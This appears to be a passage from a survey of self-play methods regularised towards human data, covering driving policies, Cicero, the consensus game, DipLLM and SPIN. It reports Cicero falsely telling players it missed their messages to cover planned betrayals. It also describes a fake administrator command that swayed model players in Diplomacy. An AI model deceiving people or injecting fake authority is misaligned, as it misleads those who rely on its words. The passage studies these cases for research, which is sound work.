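No human drove against any of these policies. A recorded driver keeps going even if the policy's car pulls out in front, while a live driver might brake, honk or swerve. The test can count collisions that a live driver would have prevented, and it cannot reveal failures that arise only when people respond.

A low at-fault rate in this test can be misleading. Policies trained directly against the recordings had rates of just 0.2% to 0.3%, lower than any self-play policy, but 0.8% to 1.2% when driving among copies of themselves. They had probably learned to avoid cars that never react rather than to share the road with cars that do.

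The researchers also tested the 200 scenes in which the recording car's path crossed the most other paths. In these scenes, the at-fault rate was 4.9% without the penalty and 2.1% to 3.0% with it, depending on the amount of human data. The imitation model scored 2.7%, so spiced self-play lost most of its lead over imitation where coordination mattered most. When the other cars braked according to a simple rule instead of following recordings, the rates were 3.8% without the penalty and 2.2% to 3.6% with it. The penalty still seems to help when other cars react, but less clearly.

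Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggested having people drive alongside the policies in virtual reality. Diplodocus had a comparable test when it played against 62 people. Without such a test, the driving results show only that the policies are compatible with recordings of human drivers.

### A larger reference model

The reference model can be large. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used an imitation model about 50 times the size of the policy it guided, trained on the full Waymo dataset. The reference took the whole scene as input, while the policy took only its surroundings. *SPACER* trained the policy for one billion steps with a reverse KL penalty and a reward for actions that were likely under the reference.

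Waymo's realism score compares speeds, distances and positions on the road in 32 simulations of each scene with the recorded values. The method scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the imitation model. It also simulated traffic about ten times faster than an imitation model, which is useful for testing other driving systems.

The quality of the reference mattered surprisingly little here too. A reference with a tenth of the parameters scored only 0.636 by itself, but the policy trained with it reached 0.732. In spiced self-play, 30 minutes of data raised the realism score from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data did not raise it further.

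Most of the improvement came from the KL penalty. In a separate comparison, the task reward alone gave 0.70, adding the likelihood reward gave 0.69, and adding the KL penalty instead gave 0.73. The likelihood reward is the part of the reverse KL that favours probable actions, without the part that favours variety. With this reward alone, the best policy always takes the reference's most likely action. Dropping the variety part had helped in the translation game, where one good message was enough, but realistic traffic has to include the whole range of what drivers do.

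The realism score has its own flaws because it rewards matching the recording. Chang and colleagues describe a simulated driver that scored badly for driving safely straight on where the recorded driver had turned into a car park. The score can even reward a policy for repeating a collision that appears in the recording only because of sensor errors.

### Writing the conventions into the reward

Other researchers use no recorded driving behaviour and define good driving through the reward. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called Gigaflow. The reward covered reaching goals, avoiding collisions, following the lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. Each car had its own random weights for these terms, and the policy could not observe other cars' weights,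 so it had to cope with both cautious and reckless drivers.

With safe settings for every car, the policy averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents. All the cars were copies of the policy, so a convention that only they shared would not have caused incidents. The policy also set records on three outside benchmarks. In 44,097 scenes based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions, and the researchers judged it responsible for five. Because the other cars in that test could brake and people decided who was at fault, this result can't be compared with the 0.7% for spiced self-play.

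Human conventions still enter this kind of training through the map and the reward. Each lane on the map has a direction, and cars earn reward for following it. The training maps included mirror images, so the policy could learn to use the map to tell which side of the road to drive on.

This approach works less well for conventions that are hard to write down. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes similar policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia. In 63 test encounters, a car on a main road met a car on a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, so the policies had learned a safe way to decide who goes first, but it was not the one in the traffic code. The car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters, and hiding the line changed what happened in only one.

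The researchers set no penalty for crossing these lines because a car should stop there only when it has to give way. They have not found a general way to tell whether a car has given way, which they would need in order to reward it, so they suggest learning such behaviour from human data. The rules they did write sometimes had loopholes. The penalty for running a red light applied only in the lane entering the junction, so some cars crossed through the oncoming lane. The researchers' policies were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on far less experience, so scale may account for some of the failures.

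The best case for reward design comes from Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*. They trained without human demonstrations, using detailed traffic rules, random variation and extra road users that followed simple programs. They compared realism with results from Chang and colleagues:

| Method | Vehicle realism | Vehicle collisions | Pedestrian and cyclist realism |
|---|---|---|---|
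| Plain self-play | 0.710 | 3.8% | 0.648 |
| Human-regularised PPO | 0.716 | 4.4% | 0.668 |
| Chang and colleagues | 0.741 | 3.6% | 0.729 |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.740 | 0.6% | 0.688 |

For vehicles, careful design matched the large human reference on realism and produced far fewer collisions. It did less well for pedestrians and cyclists, whose behaviour is harder to capture in lanes and signals. Wu and colleagues report that driving on the left emerged without explicit supervision, but their maps record each lane's direction and the reward penalises driving against it.

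Policies of this kind can also train systems that work from camera images. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) used one to teach a larger network. The network scored 38.5 in a photorealistic simulator, while versions of the same design trained on human trajectories scored 35.7 and 38.1.

Reward design is therefore a serious alternative to the penalty when experts can state the conventions and a simulator can check them. Human data is most useful for habits that don't meet both conditions, such as giving way. Spiced self-play produced some of these habits with a reward of only three terms.

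### Whether the result carries over to language

Words are conventions too, and a task reward often doesn't determine what they mean. A small sample of human data could in principle establish their meanings, as it establishes driving conventions, but language probably needs more data for several reasons.

Language has far more conventions than driving, and many of them are rare. Lowe and colleagues' colour example showed that human data fixes a word's meaning only if the data covers that word or all the others. A sample large enough to cover every common traffic situation would miss most of a language's vocabulary, and there are even more ways to combine words.

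The reward also does less to correct mistakes in language than in driving, where a departure from human habits often causes a collision. In Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game, a private meaning for "Mike has a hat" helped the trained pair succeed, so the reward reinforced the drift. In such cases, the human reference has to prevent more of the drift, and do so in situations unlike its training data. A driving policy that strays still encounters roads and cars, but a drifting language model can produce text unlike anything in a small human sample.

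Language models have an advantage because their reference model has usually been trained on an enormous amount of human text. Methods that add a small share of human data to language model self-play also draw on that earlier training. The reference models in spiced self-play began with no knowledge of driving, so its 30 minutes of human data is not comparable to adding 30 minutes' worth of text to a pretrained language model.

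## Cicero, the consensus game and DipLLM: the same search applied to language models

Diplodocus played without messages, so its conventions concerned only moves. Three other systems combined the same kind of penalised search with a language model. Each took its language or conventions from a model trained on human data and used the search to find a strategy.

### Cicero: planned moves steer the dialogue

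*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, a Meta agent that plays the full game of Diplomacy and negotiates in English. Players negotiate in private messages, and their promises are not binding. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. Players used many of these to arrange exact moves, so one misunderstanding could ruin a plan.

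The researchers started with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, already trained on internet text, and trained it to imitate about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games. Its input included the earlier conversation, the board and the sender's rating. This training alone produces messages that resemble the players' but aren't based on a plan, so the researchers added an *intent* to the input, which lists the orders that the sender and the recipient are expected to give. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the model might write a request for that support.

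Human messages do not come with intents, and the orders that players later submitted are a poor substitute, because people lie and change their minds. The researchers worked the intents out as follows:

1. Train a model to predict two players' orders from their conversation, using only cases in which the players appeared to be honest.
2. For each message in the data, cut off the conversation just after it and add an artificial line of agreement.
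3. Treat the orders that the model now predicts as the message's intent.
4. Train the dialogue model to write each message given its intent.

Experts then rated messages from three versions of the dialogue model in 126 game situations:

| Input to the dialogue model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
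| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

During play, the intent contained the orders Cicero planned to give that turn and whichever of the recipient's likely orders would help Cicero most. Cicero revised both after every message.

Cicero's dialogue model learned only from human messages, not from reward, so self-play could not make its English drift, though reward did affect what Cicero proposed. Lazaridou and colleagues' best speaker worked similarly, choosing among captions from a fixed model.

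### A reference that depends on the conversation

Cicero predicted the other players' actions using variants of piKL-hedge, the penalised search from the earlier Diplomacy work. The predicted policy is again proportional to ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the expected score, but the imitation policy ρ now takes the conversation as input as well as the board, so a promise changes ρ.

Suppose England promises to withdraw a fleet, and this raises the reference probability of withdrawal from 30% to 90%. Attacking would still earn England 0.02 more. At λ = 0.01, the predicted probability of withdrawal rises from about 5% to 55%. Cicero treated a promise as evidence and weighed it against the other player's incentive to break it, without trying to detect lies during play.

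In one of the paper's examples, Cicero is playing France and offers England a truce, and the paper compares three possible replies. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw and pulls back its own fleet. If England is hostile, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and keeps its defences in place. If England asks it to give up two more positions in return, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies where they are.

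Cicero made a separate prediction for each player from the messages it had exchanged with that player, since the other players could not have read them. It then chose the orders with the highest value of Q(a) + λ log ρ(a), with λ = 0.003. Orders that people give a tenth as often as others therefore need a Q about 0.007 higher to score the same. As in Diplodocus, the penalty for departing from human play was weaker on the agent's own orders than on its predictions of other players.

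The expected scores came from a value network that learned through self-play with penalised search. Simulating conversations in all those games would have taken too much computation, so the copies played without messages. They shared one reference policy over the combined orders of all seven players. Suppose England and France attack together in half of all human games and both hold in the other half. With separate references, one of them would attack alone half the time. A shared reference keeps their orders matched, and so retains the effect of the human players' conversations.

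### Filtering the messages

The dialogue model still produced nonsense, contradicted its intents and gave away plans. Cicero therefore wrote several candidate messages and passed them through filters.

One filter combined 16 classifiers trained to distinguish human messages from corrupted or machine-written ones. It caught 83% of the nonsense in a test set of 362 messages. Another filter removed messages that made the intended orders less likely. It caught 65% of the messages that experts had marked as contradicting the intent, while discarding 24% of all messages.

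A third filter estimated how each message would change the other players' policies and removed messages that would lower Cicero's expected score. This was necessary because a message that honestly reflects Cicero's intent can warn a player of a planned attack. Experts preferred messages that passed the filter to messages that failed it in only 62% of comparisons, so the filter was fairly weak at identifying which messages were wise to send.

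### Results in the online league

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4% and equally skilled players would average 14.3%. It finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

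Nobody told the opponents which games included an AI. One player mentioned a suspicion after a game, but no message during play suggested that anyone had noticed. Bakhtin and colleagues think the short negotiations helped the AI go unnoticed, because people in a hurry make mistakes similar to the AI's.

### How much the talking contributed

The league results do not separate Cicero's negotiating from its tactics. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tried to separate them in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They first ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, with three of the seven able to send messages. Copies that sent only messages about moves finished with 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages from old games, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Talking made no measurable difference, though copies of one agent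 probably learn less from each other's messages than different players would.

The researchers then ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, knowing that some opponents were AI. Cicero won 20 of them. Because it held 99 of the 168 seats, it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. With each of the seven countries, it finished with more centres on average than the people who played that country.

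Before each negotiation, the players recorded their planned orders. A program then compared these plans with the moves discussed and the final orders. It counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient adopted a move not in their original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
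| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. Cicero broke fewer commitments, but only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, so the small differences in that column are uncertain. The program also missed general promises, such as an agreement to be allies.

Cicero had learned its wording from human messages, but people still trusted it less than they trusted one another. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They also reported lying to it more often, in about 5% of the messages they sent it, compared with 2% of those they sent each other.

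Cicero was not always honest. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the system. When Cicero planned to betray someone, its candidate messages revealed the plan, so the value filter rejected them all and Cicero went silent. On the next turn, it would often write something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Players often accepted this and kept cooperating, at least the first time.

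That excuse was false, and nothing in the design would have prevented it. Intents describe moves, so they constrained what Cicero said about its plans but not how it explained its silence. Zijlstra presumes that the excuse came from the training data, where people often apologise this way after a silence. If so, Cicero learned the deception through imitation, and the search created the situations in which it was used.

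Cicero also evaluated messages only by their effect on the current turn's moves. It had no model of how a conversation might build or damage a relationship over a whole game, which may help explain its weak persuasion.

### The consensus game: a model against its own second opinion

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applied the penalised search to answering questions. One can ask a language model for an answer, or show it an answer and ask whether it is correct. The two methods often give conflicting results. The consensus game treats them as two players, a *generator* and a *discriminator*, and looks for an answer they agree on.

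A coin toss determines whether the generator is told to give a correct or an incorrect answer, which it picks from a fixed list. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both score 1 if the guess is right. This is a signalling game like those in the language drift experiments, and it has the same weakness. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the players can score perfectly by using "Nairobi" to signal "correct" and "Honolulu" to signal "incorrect".

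A reverse KL penalty therefore holds each player close to its initial policy, which comes from the language model. Let G₁(y|v) be the generator's initial probability of answer y under instruction v. After t rounds, its new policy is

G(y|v) ∝ exp( [ Q(y|v) + λ log G₁(y|v) ] / [ 1/(ηt) + λ ] ).

Q(y|v) is half the average probability that the discriminator has so far assigned to v given y. The factor of one half comes from the coin toss. The discriminator follows the same rule with the roles reversed. The rule is piKL-hedge's update with the numerator and denominator divided by ηt. The researchers set η and λ to 0.1 for both players.

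Suppose the only possible answers are Honolulu, which is correct, and Nairobi. When prompted for a correct answer, the generator initially picks Honolulu 40% of the time, so it slightly favors the wrong answer. When prompted for an incorrect answer, it picks Honolulu 60% of the time. The discriminator initially gives Honolulu an 80% chance of being correct and Nairobi 20%, so it favors the right answer fairly confidently.

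For the first update, compare the generator's two answers when the instruction is "correct". The discriminator's opinion favours Honolulu by ½ × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3. The generator's own reference favours Nairobi by 0.1 × log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.04. The difference, 0.26, is divided by 10 + 0.1, which leaves 0.026, so the probability of Honolulu becomes 1/(1 + exp(−0.026)), or about 51%. Repeating the update gives:

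| Updates | Generator picks Honolulu when told to be correct | Discriminator judges Honolulu correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 80% |
| 1 | 51% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 53% |
| 100 | 59% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 99.7% |

The first update almost erases both players' preferences, because 1/(ηt) starts at 10 and dominates the denominator. As this term shrinks, the reference policies regain their influence, and each player's growing preference reinforces the other's.

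In this symmetrical example, both players settle on the answer the more confident player initially prefers. If the generator had started at 90% for Nairobi, both would have ended up there. The penalty at λ = 0.1 is also too weak to rule out the wrong agreement. If the players had already settled on Nairobi, they would stay there, and the generator would pick Honolulu less than 1% of the time when told to be correct. As on the narrow road at low λ, the starting point determines which convention they reach.

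The researchers call this method *equilibrium ranking* and tested it on LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. The table shows accuracy on school and exam questions (MMLU), science questions (ARC-Challenge), reading comprehension (RACE-high) and choosing the more helpful, honest or harmless answer (HHH).

| Benchmark | Parameters | Plain generator | Initial generator policy | Initial discriminator policy | Equilibrium ranking |
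|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 billion | 30.4 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| MMLU | 13 billion | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7 billion | 47.3 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 13 billion | 51.9 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.4 |
| RACE-high | 7 billion | 46.4 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 56.4 |
| RACE-high | 13 billion | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| HHH | 7 billion | 59.3 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 71.5 |
| HHH | 13 billion | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

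The gains over the plain generator range from 1 to 15 points and do not vary consistently with model size. On ARC-Challenge, the smaller model beat the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which scored 56.0 without the method.

Much of the improvement came from the generator's initial policy, which was set before the game began. To form it, the researchers compared each answer's probability under the usual prompt with its probability under a prompt for an incorrect answer. This discounts answers that are likely under both prompts. On ARC-Challenge, this step accounts for 9 points of the smaller model's 11-point gain, and the game added about 2. On RACE-high, the game added 3 to 4 points.

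In the larger model's HHH result, a poor generator made a better discriminator worse. Keeping the discriminator closer to its initial policy (λ = 1) and letting the generator move further from its own (λ = 0.01) raised the score from 61.1 to 70.6. When the models had to write out solutions to school mathematics problems, equilibrium ranking scored 15.1% and 23.0%, about the same as a majority vote over the same solutions (14.7% and 22.5%).

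The method needs no training, and 5,000 updates take about a fifth of a second. But it can only rank the answers on its list, and the generator and discriminator both come from the same model. If both favor the same wrong answer, the search will increase the probability they assign to it.

### DipLLM: one decision per unit

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, returned to Diplomacy without messages and trained the language model Llama 3 (eight billion parameters) to choose the orders. The model receives the board as text and learns to imitate the results of a penalised search, so it can play without searching.

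A player can control up to 34 units, each with about 26 possible orders, which makes too many combinations to consider together. DipLLM instead chooses orders for one unit at a time. Each prompt contains the board, the orders already chosen for earlier units and a list of candidate orders for the next one. Language models write text the same way, choosing each word based on the previous ones.

The training target for a full set of orders a is

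π*(a) ∝ exp( Q(a) + β log ρ(a) ),

where ρ is the human-like reference and β plays the part of λ. The formula leaves out piKL-hedge's division by λ. This keeps the order in which it ranks the actions but makes the probabilities more even when β is below 1.

To get a target for one unit, the method adds up the weights exp(Q + β log ρ) of every full set of orders that is still possible. Suppose one army can attack or hold, a second can support the attack or hold, and the weights are 6 for a supported attack, 1 for an attack alone, 1 for support without an attack and 2 for both holding. The first army should then attack with probability 7/10, and if it does, the second should support it with probability 6/7. Multiplying these gives 6/10, the probability of a supported attack in the original target. Xu and colleagues prove that this works for any number of units.

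In practice, the sum over later units' orders is too expensive. The training procedure is therefore simpler:

1. Let DipNet, an older network that imitates human players, play games of Diplomacy.
2. In each position, run piKL-hedge for 256 iterations with DipNet as the reference and β = 0.1.
3. Take a set of orders from the search and compute its value of Q + β log ρ.
4. Split the set into one training example per unit, and use that value as an approximation for every unit.
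5. Train the language model to give high probability to each order, with more weight on orders of higher value.

The human reference shapes the examples, but no separate penalty holds the language model close to it during training.

Both the split and the training were essential. One agent played against six copies of DipNet in each test:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained, all orders at once | 0.2% |
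| Trained, all orders at once | 0.8% |
| Untrained, one unit at a time | 9.9% |
| Trained, one unit at a time | 29.4% |

In a mixed pool where no agent used search during play, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%, with standard errors of 0.3 points or less. DipNet scored 1.8%. One DipLLM against six copies of Cicero scored 16.7%, or 20.2% with ten rounds of search. Seven equal players would average 14.3%, so DipLLM was modestly better than Cicero. It needed only 10% to 20% of Cicero's computing time per turn.

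DipLLM trained on about 500 games, which the researchers put at 1.5% of Cicero's data. They estimated Cicero's number of games from its hardware use, because its developers had not published it. The comparison also leaves out the human games behind DipNet, the reinforcement learning behind the value function, and Llama's training text, all of which DipLLM relied on. The result is better evidence that a language model can learn from an existing search using few games than that it needs little data overall.

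Unlike Cicero, DipLLM does not negotiate, and it played only against other programs. The researchers also did not measure how well it predicts human orders, so these scores cannot show whether it kept the human conventions in its reference.

### Later language model agents for Diplomacy

General language models can now play the full game without Diplomacy training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) wrote software that describes the board in text and lets any model negotiate and give orders. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid. Prompts that urged models to attack cut one small model's share of hold orders from 59% to 24% and raised another model's wins from three games in ten to nine in ten.

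Messages that work on a model may not work on people. In one experiment, a model had to win over six hostile players, all copies of the same small model. A message posing as an administrator's command shifted their allegiance more than twice as far as the best ordinary form of persuasion. An agent trained for reward against such partners could learn to send fake commands instead of negotiating, just as the bargaining agents learned to exploit a partner that gave in too easily.

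*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compared how often people and models used eight tactics, such as reassurance, apology and discussing specific moves. Training on 18,420 messages from successful human players brought three models closer to the human pattern, though they still differed in how often they reassured others or shared personal thoughts. The training used only imitation, and the researchers did not test whether it helped the models win.

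In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case, reward training without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen3, an open model with 235 billion parameters, on full games of Diplomacy. The model earned 1 point for each supply centre gained and 0.02 for each message sent while players were planning moves.

In the run that improved, the model increasingly wrote as a Napoleonic emperor with royal titles. It also began to send duplicate messages, which the reward encouraged, and to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which the reward did not encourage. Some of its output switched between languages or was garbled. These habits resemble the drift that Cicero's developers avoided by never training its dialogue model for reward. But there was no matching run with a penalty for departing from a human reference,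 so the experiment cannot show which habits such a penalty would have prevented.

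## SPIN: self-play against human demonstrations

Unlike Diplomacy and driving, most requests to a language model don't come with a score. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, a self-play method that doesn't require one. SPIN needs only prompts with good answers, the same data that supervised fine-tuning uses. In each round, a new version of the model plays against the previous version by learning to prefer the dataset's answer to the one the previous version generated.

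### One round of SPIN

SPIN starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning on the dataset. Each round works as follows:

1. Let the current model, p, answer prompts from the dataset.
2. Pair each of its answers, y′, with the dataset's answer to the same prompt, y.
3. Train a new model, π, to make y more probable relative to y′.
4. Make π the current model and return to step 1.

The loss for one pair is

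log( 1 + exp(−g) ), where g = λ [ log( π(y)/p(y) ) − log( π(y′)/p(y′) ) ].

The ratio π(y)/p(y) is the factor by which training has changed the probability of the dataset's answer, and π(y′)/p(y′) is the same factor for the model's own answer. The gap g is positive when the first factor is larger. The outer function flattens toward zero as g grows, so pairs that the new model already separates well have little further effect.

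Suppose the current model gives the dataset's answer a probability of 0.02 and its own answer 0.10. (Real answers are long and have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) Before training, both ratios are 1, so g is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 0.04 and 0.05, the ratios become 2 and ½, and the difference between their logarithms is log 4, or about 1.39. The loss then falls to 0.22 at λ = 1 but only to 0.63 at λ = 0.1, so with the smaller λ the probabilities have to move much further to reduce the loss by the same amount.

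This is the loss used in *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers after a person or another model has picked the better one. SPIN skips the picking step by assuming that the dataset's answer is better.

Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a game between two players. One scores answers and tries to score the dataset's answers above the model's. The other writes answers to get high scores, with a KL penalty of strength λ for moving away from the current model p. If the scores are f, the penalised solution from the first section is proportional to p exp(f/λ). SPIN restricts the scores to the form λ log(π/p), where π is a language model. The solution is then π itself, so training the scorer also produces the next writer. The penalty keeps the new model near the current one, and human data enters only through the winning answers.

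### Why it stops at the data

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The dataset contains A 60% of the time, and the current model gives it 20% of the time. In 48% of pairs (0.6 × 0.8), A comes from the dataset and B from the model, so training pushes towards A. In 8% (0.4 × 0.2), it is the other way round. In the remaining 44%, the answers match, so the pair has no effect. On balance, the model moves towards A. Once it also gives A 60% of the time, the two kinds of opposing pair make up 24% each and their effects cancel.

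Chen and colleagues prove that a model matching the data is at a minimum of the loss for any λ. They also show where a round ends if training finds the exact minimum. Writing d for the distribution of answers in the data, the new model is

π(a) ∝ p(a)^(1 − 1/λ) d(a)^(1/λ).

The table applies this formula to the example. It shows how often the model gives answer A.

| λ | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
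|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 26% | 32% | 37% |
| 2 | 20% | 38% | 49% | 55% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 20% | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

When λ is above 1, the model approaches the data gradually. At λ = 1 it matches the data after one round. Below 1 it overshoots, and at 0.5 or less it never settles. The experiments used λ = 0.1 in every round but the last. The actual training stopped long before the exact minimum, after two passes over the data at a low learning rate, which is presumably why the swings in the bottom row did not appear. The theory therefore identifies where the process can stop changing but explains little about the path it took in these experiments.

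The resting point also limits how good the model can get, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A round that overshoots may temporarily make the model more accurate than the data. If A is the correct answer, for example, a model that always gives A is right more often than a dataset that only sometimes does. But the loss does not reward correctness. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) gives an example from spreadsheets, where plain SPIN penalises A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 because the dataset has SUM(A1:A5). The two formulas give the same result, so the training signal is contradictory.

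### The original results

Chen and colleagues used a version of Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, already trained on a dataset of conversations, UltraChat200k. They ran four rounds with 50,000 prompts from the same dataset. The average covers six benchmarks, including the three shown.

| Training | Average | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Exam questions (MMLU) |
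|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |
| More supervised fine-tuning | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |
| DPO | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 |

One more pass of supervised fine-tuning made the model slightly worse, so SPIN learned something from the data that plain imitation had not. It also beat DPO, which used about 62,000 additional pairs that GPT-4 had judged. Generating new answers in each round helped too, because training longer on the first round's answers did not match the second round's score.

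Supervised fine-tuning only raises the probability of the dataset's answers, while SPIN also lowers the probability of whatever the model currently gets wrong. For example, when asked how people commute in Southampton, the starting model invented exact percentages. The dataset's answer begins by saying it has no current data. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer began similarly and contained no percentages.

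The model may have learned the form of such answers better than the substance. Asked about the economy of Horsham, another English town, the third-round model first wrote that it had no recent data, then gave growth forecasts to a tenth of a percentage point and attributed them to a 2019 report.

The gains shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 0.19 in the fourth. The researchers cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value after the second round and raised λ from 0.1 to 5 for the last round. The shrinking gains could mean the model was approaching its ceiling, but both changes make the steps smaller, so the gains would probably have shrunk even if the model was still far from matching the data.

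The UltraChat demonstrations were also written by OpenAI's models rather than by people, so SPIN could at best match the writing of another AI system. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that demonstrations typically come from human experts but sometimes from a large model such as GPT-4. The experiment can show how well SPIN copies a dataset, but it is weaker evidence about whether SPIN keeps a model close to human language.

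### α-SPIN: a pull towards the base model

SPIN's penalty moves with the model, so Alami and colleagues added a second one, for moving away from the base model that training began with. Because the two penalties amount to one towards a geometric mixture, their method, α-SPIN, only has to replace p in SPIN's loss with a policy proportional to

p(a)^α base(a)^(1−α).

At α = 1 this is SPIN. At α = 0 the loss compares the new model with the base model in every round. The model still trains, because the dataset's answer is still labelled as preferred in every pair. α-SPIN settles between the base model and the data. In the earlier example, with λ = 2 and the base model at 20%, exact training would settle at 60% for α = 1, 56% for α = 0.95, 47% for α = 0.8 and 31% for α = 0.

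Alami and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. When α was below 0.8, the model stayed so close to the base that its benchmark scores hardly rose from round to round. They therefore report results only for α = 0.95, which puts almost all of the penalty's weight on the last iterate.

Chen and colleagues also varied the opponents, the models that write the losing answers. Their formal algorithm uses only the latest model, but in their experiments they also reused answers from the previous round, from the second round on. The table shows average scores on the same six benchmarks.

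| Source of the losing answers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last two models | 46.65 | 47.19 | 47.60 |
| Last model only | 46.63 | 46.57 | 46.69 |

The average rose by 0.95 points over the three rounds with two past models as opponents, but barely moved with one. The two settings are identical in the first round, when only the base model exists, so differences in that round give an idea of the noise. The averages differ by 0.02 points there, but the mathematics scores differ by 1.13 (19.33 and 18.20). The final gap of 0.91 points in the average may well be real, but it comes from one small model.

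Both rows use the same α, so the table is evidence about opponents but not about whether the pull towards the base model helps. Alami and colleagues tested that by comparing α-SPIN with SPIN on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by a language model. α-SPIN appeared to do better in the humanities and sciences, while the two were similar in mathematics, coding and extracting information. This is weak support for the penalty, and the narrow range of useful α suggests that SPIN caused little harmful drift on this dataset.

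Training against older opponents has a precedent in game theory. In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player responds to the average of the other's past behaviour instead of the latest move. In SPIN, once a model stops making a mistake, it no longer produces examples of it, so a later round could bring the mistake back. Answers from older models help by keeping those examples in the training data.

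Alami and colleagues tried averaging over all past models, both with and without the pull towards the base model. With the pull, writing, humanities and science improved slightly, and reasoning got slightly worse. The improvements were larger without it.

In another experiment, the researchers drew the losing answers from the geometric mixture to match the loss. Word-by-word mixing only approximates this mixture, so they trained a separate model to imitate it. Performance fell from the second round onwards, and they suspect the settings used to train that model were the cause.

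### Why SPIN becomes unstable

Later experiments found that SPIN's scores could fall after a few rounds. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute this to SPIN's loss, which depends only on the gap between the model's answer and the dataset's. When the two answers are identical, the gap is zero for every possible model, so all models have the same loss. They argue that the training signal therefore disappears as the model improves.

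That argument holds exactly only when the two answers in a pair match word for word. In the example with answers A and B, a model that matches the data still produces many pairs whose answers differ. Any move away from 60% would raise the average loss, so the loss still has a single best model. But each of these pairs pushes the model toward one answer or the other, and the pushes cancel only on average. When the model is close to matching the data, training on a limited sample may mostly follow chance differences between pairs.

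Another problem is that SPIN's loss depends only on the gap, so halving the probability of both answers leaves the loss unchanged. In the researchers' experiments, the dataset's answers became less probable than under the previous model. The gap still widened because the model's own answers lost probability even faster.

SPACE, the method they propose instead, judges each answer separately as coming from the dataset or from the model. With equal numbers of both, its loss for a pair is

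log( 1 + p(y)/π(y) ) + log( 1 + π(y′)/p(y′) ).

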